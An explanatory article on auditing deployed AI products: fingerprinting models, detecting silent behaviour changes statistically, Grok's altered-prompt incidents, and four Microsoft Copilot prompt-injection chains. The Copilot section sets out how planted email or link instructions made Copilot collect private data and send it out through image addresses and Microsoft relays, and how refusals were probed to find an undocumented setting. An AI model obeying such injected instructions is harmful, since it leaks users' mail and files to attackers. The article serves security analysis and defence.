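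A stranger who can reach an unprotected Ollama server can use or delete its models without exploiting any flaw. LeakIX reports that Ollama's maintainers do not plan to add a login. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, reports that since March 2026 the security company Tenable has rated an Ollama server without a login at 10.0, the highest score on the CVSS severity scale.

A hobbyist whose server is misused may lose only some electricity, but a clinic whose model can search patient records could have those records stolen. SentinelOne found configurations that suggest retrieval-augmented generation, but it doesn't report that any server leaked private documents. It also found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, and it calls these hosts the most serious risk in its data. A host can advertise tool calling because its model is able to request tools, even if the owner hasn't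 connected any, so the share of servers that could take harmful actions is likely well below 48%.

### Working out which model is behind a product

A scan of Ollama servers returns the names of the models on them. Most commercial products don't reveal which model they use, so an outsider has to infer it from the product's answers. Attackers may try this because an attack designed for one model often works better than a general one. Auditors may do it to check, for example, whether a vendor uses the model it advertises.

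Asking a product to identify itself is an obvious but unreliable method. In *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), several models' answers named ChatGPT or another company's product, usually because their developers had trained them on text from those products. A system prompt can also supply a false name. Kaya and colleagues asked website chatbots for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training material ends, but gave up because many chatbots repeated dates from the website's documents.

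Pasquini and colleagues instead identify a model by sending it eight fixed questions and studying the style of its answers. They chose questions whose answers differ greatly between models but change little when the same model has a different system prompt. Harmful requests work well, for example, because each model tends to refuse in its own words whatever its system prompt. Software converts each question and its answer into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and a small neural network combines the eight lists into one signature. The closest match in a library of signatures identifies the model.

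In tests on simulated applications, a version of the method that chose from a fixed list of 42 models identified the right one 95.3% of the time, and it reached 90% with three questions. A more flexible version, which can add new models to its library without retraining, was right 81.2% of the time on models that were not used in its training. When it was wrong, it had often confused closely related models, such as a model and a modified copy of it.

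Later researchers got much worse results from the same method. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested it with 27 newer candidate models and 18 system prompts, many of them long and written for real services. It named the right model 36.6% of the time when the library came from a single general system prompt, and 57.4% when the library covered varied prompts and the list of candidates was shorter. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested whether the method could identify the original model from which a modified one was derived. It ranked the right one first in 5 of 22 cases. Both retests come from researchers promoting a rival method, which is a reason for some caution, but both found lower accuracy and used newer models than Pasquini and colleagues did.

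Real products may also refuse fixed questions. A medical assistant, for example, may decline anything that isn't about medicine, and a commercial off-topic filter that Li and colleagues tried rejected 133 of the fixed-question method's 144 queries. Their method avoids this by asking about the product's subject. It asks every candidate model the same question as the product, gives each candidate the first part of the product's answer to continue, and then asks a follow-up question. It picks the candidate whose text is most similar to the product's in meaning and wording. The method was right 80.6% of the time with three opening questions, and 56% to 66% of the time with one. In the three-question version, the filter rejected only 3 of 54 queries.

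A vendor can partly defend against identification. Pasquini and colleagues found that replacing a model's refusals and its statements about itself cut the accuracy of their identification method by more than half. An attacker who knew of the defence could recover most of the lost accuracy by asking other kinds of question. Random variation in a model's answers also makes identification harder, even without a defence. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives this as the reason identification from answers alone is less reliable than identification with access to the model's internals.

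Besides identifying the model, answers can reveal the software and hardware it runs on. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) infers both from tiny numerical differences. An attacker could use this to find servers running software with a known flaw.

An identification with a one-in-five chance of being wrong is a lead to check against other evidence. The vendor's published list of suppliers may include the AI company, and error messages sometimes include the model's name. Even this kind of evidence can be inconclusive. The exposed keys in HiddenLayer's account were for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they don't show which company's model wrote the scribe's notes. A vendor can also change models overnight, which only repeated testing would reveal.

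### Tools behind a login

A crawl or a scan would not have found HiddenLayer's scribe in use. A web archive would include the vendor's public website, but the product sits behind a login, and nothing visible from outside shows which clinics have accounts. The same is true of most AI tools inside hospitals and firms, including those that staff have adopted without telling anyone.

Such undeclared tools appear to be common. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells digital security to hospitals. It measures what officials believe about tools missing from their records, so it can't establish how many there are.

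Bettelheim also describes a case from Ontario in 2024. A meeting assistant made by Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation and transcribed a discussion of seven patients. It then emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

An organisation that wants an inventory has to check several sources. Its network logs show connections to known AI services. Its login system lists the outside applications that staff have allowed to use their work accounts, and its device management software lists the programs and browser extensions on work computers. Invoices show what departments have bought. Each source has gaps. An AI scribe on a doctor's own phone, using a mobile connection, leaves nothing in the hospital's logs, and a free account leaves no invoice. An AI feature that an existing supplier adds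 to an approved product may go unnoticed. The Ontario assistant came in through a calendar, so a search of the hospital's computers would probably have missed it.

The patient record system is a good place to start looking for clinical tools, because a hospital can list every outside program with permission to read its records. That list should include any scribe connected in the way HiddenLayer describes, but it won't include a chatbot into which a doctor pastes a referral letter. To find out about that kind of use, the hospital mostly has to ask its staff, who are more likely to answer honestly if they won't get into trouble for it.

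## Detecting when a product's behaviour has changed

An outsider can detect a change that a vendor hasn't announced by asking the product a fixed set of questions, called probes, on a schedule and comparing the answers with a baseline collected earlier. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the product's behaviour has changed.

### ChatGPT's drift in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On a second arithmetic task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

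Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model can have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. They were objecting to many people's conclusion that GPT-4 had got worse. Models acquire their capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, and the shorter fine-tuning that follows strongly affects their behaviour.

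The prime-number results fit this objection fairly well. The prompt told GPT-4 to reason step by step. The March version did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but the June version's answers averaged four. The June version called nearly every number composite, which is enough to score about 50% when half the numbers are prime. When Chen and colleagues asked the March version for a bare yes or no, it scored 59.6%. About three-quarters of the drop could therefore come from GPT-4 no longer writing out its working.

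The distinction between a product's behaviour and its capabilities matters less for safety, because a chatbot that starts recommending dangerous doses is dangerous whatever it is still capable of. But it means a probe can establish only how a product responds to that probe.

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered openly, so they did not catch a silent change. *ChatLog* (2023) was already asking ChatGPT the same questions daily and monthly, and it found mostly small shifts. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* provides a better example of a silent change. It compared two rounds of tests of ChatGPT-5 through the same API name. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between rounds, so a change in the test itself is unlikely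 to explain the reversal.

### From one probe to forty

Suppose a tester asks a patient chatbot the same question about mixing two medicines 100 times in March and gets 3 unsafe answers. In April, 100 more trials produce 12. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of variation that chance would normally produce:

> combined rate = (3 + 12) / 200 = 0.075
>
> standard error = √(0.075 × 0.925 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.037
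>
> z = (0.12 − 0.03) / 0.037 ≈ 2.4

A z of 2.4 gives a p-value of about 0.016, which means that if the product had not changed, a gap at least this large would appear about 16 times in 1,000. The formula is only approximate with counts this small, and an exact test gives about 0.03. Both values are below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference significant.

But a tester who watches 40 probes at once gets 40 chances of a false alarm. At the 0.05 threshold, and if the probes are independent, an unchanged product has an 87% chance of setting off at least one. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the threshold by the number of probes, which gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125. The result of 0.016 is well above that. With 3 unsafe answers in March, the tester would have needed 17 in April to meet the corrected threshold.

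Ignoring the result would be a mistake, though. If the true rate had risen from 3% to 12%, a test this strict would miss the rise about four times in five. The tester should rerun that one probe with fresh trials before raising an alarm. Because the rerun tests a single probe chosen in advance, the 0.05 threshold applies again. If the true rate had been 7% or 8% all along, the rerun should produce about 7 or 8 unsafe answers, which is not significantly more than 3. Another 12 would be good grounds for an alarm. The tester can repeat the April round as often as necessary but can't go back to the March version, so a large baseline is worth collecting at the start.

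As an alternative to the Bonferroni correction, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses the Cauchy combination test to combine the p-values from all the probes into one. This test suits changes that affect only a few probes, but the combined result doesn't show which ones.

Repeating the test also causes false alarms. A tester who runs one probe every day at the 0.05 threshold should expect about 18 false alarms a year from a product that never changes.

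### Comparing whole answers

Counting unsafe answers ignores most of the text in them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare everything the model writes. They collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from an API, and the same number from a reference, which can be the same API at an earlier date. They score the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character, and then calculate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

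> distance = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new answers

If both sets come from the same model, the terms roughly cancel and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance could produce, the tester can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups, recalculate the distance and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the distance between the original sets.

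In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. The researchers disclose that one of them, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and report that they shared no results with any provider before publication.

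*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before choosing each one it gives every candidate a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and average each candidate's log probability over several requests. Their test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages, and they get a p-value from random splits of the data. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log probabilities.

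*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It searches for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely. When temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero, a model normally starts its answer to a given prompt the same way every time. On these prompts it switches between two openings, and even a tiny change to the model tends to make it use only one of them. The researchers found such prompts for about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched.

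The fourth method is a monitoring service run by the company Project VAIL and described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The service sends a fixed set of prompts every few hours, turns the answers into lists of numbers and measures the distance between rounds. It then combines the evidence from successive rounds using a method that limits false alarms. In trials, it took one round to detect a different model, a new version, new serving software or a compressed copy, and 18 rounds to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

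In the table, AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Requests per test | Cost per endpoint | Detection in controlled trials | Results on live endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: whole answers | About 250 | Under $1 a test | Median of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models | 11 of 31 differed from the reference |
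| Chauvin and colleagues: log probabilities | 10 | $0.14 a year, sampling hourly | AUC 0.915 | 37 suspected changes across 189 in over four months |
| Chauvin and colleagues: near-ties | 15 | $2.20 a year, testing hourly | AUC 0.90 | 8 lasting changes across 53 in 23 days |
| Leshin and colleagues: repeated fingerprints | 800 | Not given | Four of five kinds of change in the next round | One provider confirmed a hardware switch |

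The whole-answer test had an AUC of only 0.67 on the log-probability team's own benchmark, and it would cost $146 a year with hourly sampling. The benchmark includes many changes too small for a user to notice, so it favours very sensitive tests.

Outsiders have confirmed few of the live detections. One of the eight lasting changes matches Together AI's public changelog, which records that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a quite different one. When the log-probability team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The confirmed hardware switch followed a machine failure at the provider Parasail, so a detected change may not involve the model. None of these tests measures whether a change is harmful, so they are most useful for deciding when to run the slower safety probes.

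### Testing a chat page

These methods were designed for APIs. A patient chatbot or an AI scribe rarely gives outsiders log probabilities or control over temperature, so testers often have to go back to sending probes through the ordinary interface and counting the answers. The product's behaviour can also change while the API stays the same, as happened with Claude's coding tool in 2026.

Personalisation makes changes harder to detect, because a product that remembers earlier conversations may answer a probe differently the second time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* used new accounts and ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept one conversation from affecting the next. It could not control OpenAI's router, which moves some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons before it answers.

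A probe's results can depend heavily on whether the model's reasoning is turned on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. A tester who used only the default setting, with reasoning on, could have missed the problem.

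In a staged rollout, a vendor gives a new version to some users before the rest. If 10% of accounts have it, a tester with one account will probably miss it, and a tester with ten accounts has only a 65% chance that at least one is included. Some vendors may instead split traffic by request, which makes the change harder to detect because only some of a tester's queries reach the new version. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a test that stops as soon as it has enough evidence. On average, the test needed about 8 to 17 queries to detect a different model that served every request, and 28 to 68 when that model served only 30% of them.

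A hidden edit to the system prompt can change a product's answers without any change to the model. Tests that compare text react to such edits, but they can't distinguish them from a change of model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added system prompts to unchanged models and found that two text-based tests wrongly reported a different model 67% and 53% of the time. The paper's own test, which measures which of several equivalent tools a model prefers, such as three calendar programs, was wrong 7% of the time. An alarm set off by a prompt edit is still correct, though, if the aim is to detect a change in the product's behaviour.

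Ordinary conversation may eventually be enough to detect these edits. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained software to judge whether two conversations came from the same combination of model and system prompt. It reached an AUC of 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations from each chatbot. It also reached 0.927 on five public airline assistants, but that test compared different airlines' assistants, which probably differ more than one assistant does before and after an edit.

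### How many trials confirm a fix

Vendors often announce that they have fixed a flaw, and outsiders then try the attack again, as researchers have done with Microsoft Copilot and the AI scribe Heidi Health. A few failed attempts are weak evidence of a fix unless the attack used to work nearly every time.

If an unsafe answer appears in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing none in n trials is 0.99^n. That chance falls below 5% at 299 trials, so a tester needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. If 60 trials produce no unsafe answers, the true rate could still be about 5%, because 0.95^60 is roughly 0.05. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit when none of them produced an unsafe answer.

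The number of trials needed depends on the claim. If an attack worked 12% of the time before the fix, the tester needs 24 failed attempts in a row to be fairly confident that the rate has fallen. To claim that the rate is now below 1%, the tester needs 299 failed attempts in a row, or 473 attempts if one of them succeeds. For a product with a million consultations a week, even a 1% rate could mean thousands of unsafe answers, so 60 failed attempts in a row would offer little reassurance.

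These figures hold only if the trials are independent and the product stays the same throughout. Trials that repeat a question in one long conversation are not independent, and the product can vary between trials if the vendor rolls out the fix in stages. The figures also apply only to the attack as tested. If the vendor blocks only one wording, the product will pass 299 trials of that wording while a paraphrase still works, so a careful retest includes variations.

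A "no change" result on a wider set of probes has similar limits. Kaplan calculated the smallest change that each set of probes would detect 80% of the time. It was about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and settings, for 30 questions about self-serving behaviour, each in six wordings. For 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a test of that size would probably miss a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%. Kaplan also found that most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the scoring software, so adding questions would help more than improving the scoring.

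### Grok's changed instructions

Some changes are obvious without statistical analysis. On 14 May 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. Grok's replies on X are public, so strangers could compare them and see that the fault lay with the product. A similar change to an AI scribe would have been harder to recognise, because each clinician would have seen only their own notes.

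Two days later, Grok's maker, xAI, said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the day of the incident. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who made it. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the change bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI did not clarify whether the May change also explained replies in which Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll.

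In July, after these promises, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, including praise for Hitler. The log-probability team lists this as the third incident of 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users, and notes that xAI blamed a bad update this time. In its apology, xAI said the fault lay in software upstream of the bot, not in the underlying model.

Few vendors published their system prompts in May 2025, when a report carried by Techyes named xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies it had checked that did. A published prompt lets outsiders read the vendor's stated instructions, compare versions and look for a line that might explain a strange answer, but it doesn't show that the product is using that text now. Someone who changes the live prompt without going through review, as happened that month, has no reason to update the public copy.

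Even an accurate published prompt covers only one part of the product. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested an automatic check that compares a running system with a declared list of its parts. One test changed the temperature, and another added an instruction through the template that formats messages for the model. Between 33% and 78% of the outputs changed, but the system passed the check every time because neither the temperature nor the template was on the list. When the system prompt was reworded, the system failed every time, although its decisions stayed the same. Outsiders can't run even this check on a commercial product, because they can't inspect the running system.

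Researchers can test whether a product's answers fit its published prompt. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) describes a method that used 25 queries to tell whether two systems running the same model also shared a system prompt, with an AUC of 0.876. The method is easy to defeat, though. On one short task, adding a single sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, little better than guessing. A tester would also need to run the published prompt through the API and compare the answers with the product's. Earlier attempts to imitate chat pages this way barely narrowed the gap between API and chat page answers, so a mismatch would not prove that the vendor had published the wrong prompt.

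## Microsoft Copilot: four attack chains from 2025 to 2026

Between June 2025 and August 2026, two security companies published four attack chains against Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Each let an attacker make Copilot collect a user's private data and send it to a server the attacker controlled. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the first, EchoLeak. Varonis, which sells data security software, found the other three: Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Microsoft has fixed all four.

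Microsoft uses the name Copilot for two products with access to very different data, and a flaw in one does not necessarily affect the other. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product, can search an employee's work email, calendar and files. The consumer Copilot, which Varonis calls Copilot Personal, works with a personal account and comes with Windows and the Edge browser.

| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
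|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Enterprise | Consumer | Enterprise | Consumer |
| Finder | Aim Labs | Varonis | Varonis | Varonis |
| Reported | January 2025 | August 2025 | Not published | December 2025 |
| Fixed | May 2025 | January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Published | 11 June 2025 | By 14 January 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| CVE | CVE-2025-32711 | Varonis names none | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-24301 |
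| Microsoft's CVSS score | 9.3 | Varonis gives none | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| User action needed | Only ordinary use of Copilot | One click | One click | One click |

The Reprompt attack was public by 14 January 2026, when Underhill (2026) reported it in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. The page for Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) shows only when Varonis last updated it, which was 26 January in one version and 16 June in a later one. The Cloud Security Alliance reposted the article, Taler (2026), *Reprompt*, on 30 March, which is easy to mistake for the original publication date. The report and fix dates for Reprompt come from The Next Web.

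Varonis does not say when it reported SearchLeak. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April 2026, so Varonis had probably reported the flaw by then, possibly much earlier. Microsoft reserved EchoLeak's number about three months after Aim Labs reported that flaw. It also reserved a number for another Copilot flaw on the same day as SearchLeak's, which suggests that it reserves numbers in batches.

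### EchoLeak: an attack by email

To use EchoLeak, an attacker only had to send an email to someone whose employer used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to later ask Copilot a question that caused it to look up the email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the chain in *EchoLeak*, relying mainly on Aim Labs' own account.

Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions. The classifier missed the email because it was worded like an ordinary business request to a human colleague.

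The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee's question led Copilot to retrieve it. Copilot put the stranger's text into the same prompt as the company's confidential files, and the model followed the email's instructions. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation". No control kept outside text separate from internal documents. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two and marking outside text as untrusted. This would help, but a model can still follow instructions in text marked as untrusted.

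In the instructions, the attacker told Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from answers, but it recognised only the most common notation for them, and the attacker used another.

Browsers load images automatically, so no click was necessary. The only remaining control was the page's content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load material from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any outside address. The browser sent Teams an address containing the stolen details, and Teams passed them to the attacker's server by fetching it. Security researchers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery (SSRF). It is much older than language models, as is the kind of fault found in the PDF service behind HiddenLayer's scribe.

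Microsoft therefore had three working defences, each of which stopped the obvious version of an attack but missed a variant. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) mentions several chains that Aim Labs reported to Microsoft.

Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak, and nobody has found a victim, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production AI system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier demonstration against the same product, using a flaw from February 2024. A phishing email made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak was new because it worked without the user clicking a link, which the earlier attack required.

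### Reprompt and CoSnitch: attacks on the consumer product

Reprompt started with a link to Microsoft's Copilot site. Many AI products let a link carry a question, which the page submits as if the user had typed it. An attacker could put instructions there instead. Varonis credits earlier research by Tenable on ChatGPT and LayerX on Perplexity for this part. The theft worked much as in EchoLeak, with data leaving inside a web address. The new parts came after the click. Copilot's safeguard removed sensitive data from outgoing requests, but it checked only the first request and not a repeat of it. The attacker's server could also reply with further instructions based on each answer, so inspecting the original link would not show what data the attacker wanted. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab. Varonis published prompts for extracting the user's name, location and a summary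 of the last conversation. It said at the time that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

CoSnitch reused the link and the trick of making Copilot fetch an address with data in it. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a question in a link now only filled in the text box, and submitting it required an undocumented setting in the link. The researchers learned of that setting by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible and following up on each refusal. A model can invent details about its own design, but the researchers built the link and it worked. CoSnitch was also new in using apps that the user had connected, such as Gmail, from which the researchers extracted the text of an email containing a password. In a separate test, hidden instructions on a web page altered Copilot's long-term memory and would stay there until the user deleted them.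 Varonis sums up CoSnitch as "three vulnerabilities, one click", but in the memory test the victim also had to ask Copilot to summarise the page. Varonis also writes about theft from enterprises, but the flaw was in the consumer product, so a company's data would be at risk mainly if an employee had connected a work account.

### SearchLeak as a model of documentation

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It documents the attack chain well, partly because it is detailed enough for readers to notice what is missing.

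For the attack to work, the victim has to work for an organisation that uses the enterprise product, be logged in, and click a link. The attacker needs no account or special permissions. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft site, so a filter that looks for suspicious domains would probably let it through.

A useful report then gives the input and effect of each link in the chain, along with the control that should have stopped it.

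| Link in the chain | Input | Effect | Control that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link text becomes an instruction | Text in the address of the search page | Copilot searches the victim's mailbox and puts what it finds into an image address | Treating text from a link as a search term only |
| The browser acts too early | An answer that contains an image | The browser requests the image while Copilot is still writing | Cleaning the answer before the browser displays any of it |
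| Bing passes the request on | A request to Bing that contains an outside address | Bing's servers contact the attacker's server, and the data goes with the request | Allowing only sites that cannot relay data elsewhere |

Microsoft designed the page to convert any web code in Copilot's answer to plain text, so an image would appear as a harmless string of characters, but this happened only after the answer was finished. Because Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, the browser briefly treated the code as real and sent the request, with the data in it, before the page converted the code. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

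Varonis argues that each link is necessary because the attacker's code never gets into the answer without the first, the page neutralises it without the second, and the browser blocks the request without the third. The argument is convincing for the second and third links, since Varonis also shows the harmless text that remained after the cleaning. But Varonis doesn't report running the attack with one link removed at a time. A researcher could do some of this with a test account, for example by pointing the image directly at an outside server and confirming that the browser refuses to load it.

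The first step is necessary only to SearchLeak as published. EchoLeak's instructions arrived by email, and a similar email might have put the same kind of image into an answer. If so, blocking instructions in links would stop SearchLeak but leave its other two steps available for another attack.

Varonis's published example steals the subject line of one email. Varonis infers that an attacker could also get meeting notes, salary records and acquisition plans, because Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions. That seems reasonable, although a long document would not fit into one web address, so an attacker would need several requests or a summary. Varonis also warns about account takeover, but a login code in a subject line is useful only to someone who is already trying to get into the account, and that person would usually need the password too.

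The evidence includes screenshots, a video and a log entry from the receiving server. Stronger evidence comes from Microsoft, which confirmed the flaw in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) on 4 June, eleven days before Varonis published.

The record has much less detail about the fix. Microsoft reports that it has fully mitigated the flaw and that customers don't have to do anything, but it doesn't specify which of the three links it repaired. It classifies the flaw as command injection, which describes only the first link. Nothing in the record shows that Bing was involved or that the attack was a chain. Microsoft gave the same title to the other Copilot flaw whose number it reserved that day.

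### What ATLAS and kill-chain labels add

Researchers often label the steps of an attack with terms from a shared framework, such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A kill chain models an attack as a sequence of stages, and security teams use it to look for places to interrupt the attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven stages for attacks that begin with prompt injection: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. Privilege escalation here means jailbreaking the model, and lateral movement means spreading to other users or systems.

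Brodt and colleagues published their model before SearchLeak came out. The chain would fit the two frameworks roughly like this:

| Event in SearchLeak | Closest ATLAS technique | Kill-chain stage |
|---|---|---|
| The employee opens the link | User Execution | Initial access |
| Copilot follows the text in the link | LLM Prompt Injection | Initial access |
| Copilot searches the mailbox | Data from AI Services | Actions on objective |
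| The browser requests the image | LLM Response Rendering | Actions on objective |
| Bing contacts the attacker's server | None specific to AI | Actions on objective |

On this reading, SearchLeak uses only two of the seven stages. It doesn't need a jailbreak, because the product is meant to search email. Brodt and colleagues assign four stages to EchoLeak, counting the email's presence in the mailbox as persistence, and five to Reprompt, in which the attacker's server could keep sending new instructions. But SearchLeak could reach a company's files, which Reprompt could not, so the number of stages is a poor guide to how much harm an attack could do.

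Brodt and colleagues use the number of stages as evidence that attacks are becoming more sophisticated. In the 36 incidents and studies they examined, early attacks had two or three stages and some recent ones had five. However, they chose prominent cases, and deciding which stages an attack includes takes some judgement. They count "at least twenty-one" attacks with four or more stages in one part of the paper and at least fifteen in another. They present the model as an aid to thinking and "not a rigid taxonomy", and it works well enough for that purpose.

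The labels are most useful for comparing attacks. A security team that has prepared for one case of LLM Response Rendering can search for others and check whether the same defence would have worked. The kill chain also shows that a company can still prevent data from leaving after the model has followed a hostile instruction. Neither framework identifies what an engineer would need to repair in SearchLeak. Two of its three links are ordinary web flaws, the early rendering and the fault in Bing, and the labels above describe only what those flaws let the attacker do.

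### Why the severity scores disagree

Microsoft labelled SearchLeak "Critical" but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as "medium" on that scale. The label comes from Microsoft's own severity ratings, and the score comes from a public formula. The label and score also differ for other flaws, such as the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), which Microsoft labelled Critical and which has a score of 5.3.

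The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government runs, scored SearchLeak at 7.5. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that a single answer separates the two scores. Microsoft's entry of 4 June states that the attack requires action by a user, while the NVD's own entry of 8 June states that it doesn't. The CVSS formula adds a number for the possible impact to a number for how easy the attack is:

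> impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
>
> ease, if a user must act = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × **0.62** = 2.835
>
> ease, if no user must act = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × **0.85** = 3.887
>
> Microsoft: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.43, rounded up to 6.5
>
> NVD: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, rounded up to 7.5

The 0.56 represents a serious loss of confidentiality with no other damage. The other fixed values mean that the attack works over the internet, is simple and requires no account. Microsoft was right to score the attack as requiring user action, since SearchLeak works only if somebody clicks. The Next Web reported that the NVD also showed 6.5, perhaps because the database displays the vendor's score next to its own.

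It is tempting to explain EchoLeak's 9.3 by the fact that it needed no click. That accounts for less than half of the gap. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database that reproduces both assessments of EchoLeak, shows two further differences in Microsoft's answers. Microsoft judged that EchoLeak affected systems beyond the vulnerable one, which CVSS calls a change of scope, and that an attacker could alter some data as well as read it. Starting from SearchLeak and changing one answer at a time gives:

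> SearchLeak as Microsoft scored it: 6.5
>
> with no click needed: 7.5
>
> and with a change of scope: 8.6
>
> and with a limited ability to alter data: 9.3, the score for EchoLeak

SearchLeak would have scored 8.2 if Microsoft had rated it like EchoLeak in everything except the click. The difference in scope is hard to justify from the published accounts, because both attacks used Copilot to take data from mailboxes and files and a second Microsoft service to send it out. Microsoft may have had reasons that it did not publish. A required click doesn't always lead to a low score. MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* describes another flaw in the enterprise product, which Microsoft scored 9.3 with a change of scope, although it requires user action.

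The NVD gave both EchoLeak and SearchLeak 7.5, with the same answer to every scoring question, so its scores don't distinguish an attack that needs a click from one that doesn't. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the two differently. It assessed EchoLeak as possible to automate, with a "total" technical impact. According to vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026), it assessed SearchLeak as not possible to automate, with a "partial" impact.

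CoSnitch's score of 8.8 reflects Microsoft's assessment that the flaw could seriously harm confidentiality, data integrity and service availability. The altered memories would explain the integrity rating, but nothing in Varonis's account involves making Copilot unavailable. Without the availability rating, the score would be 8.1.

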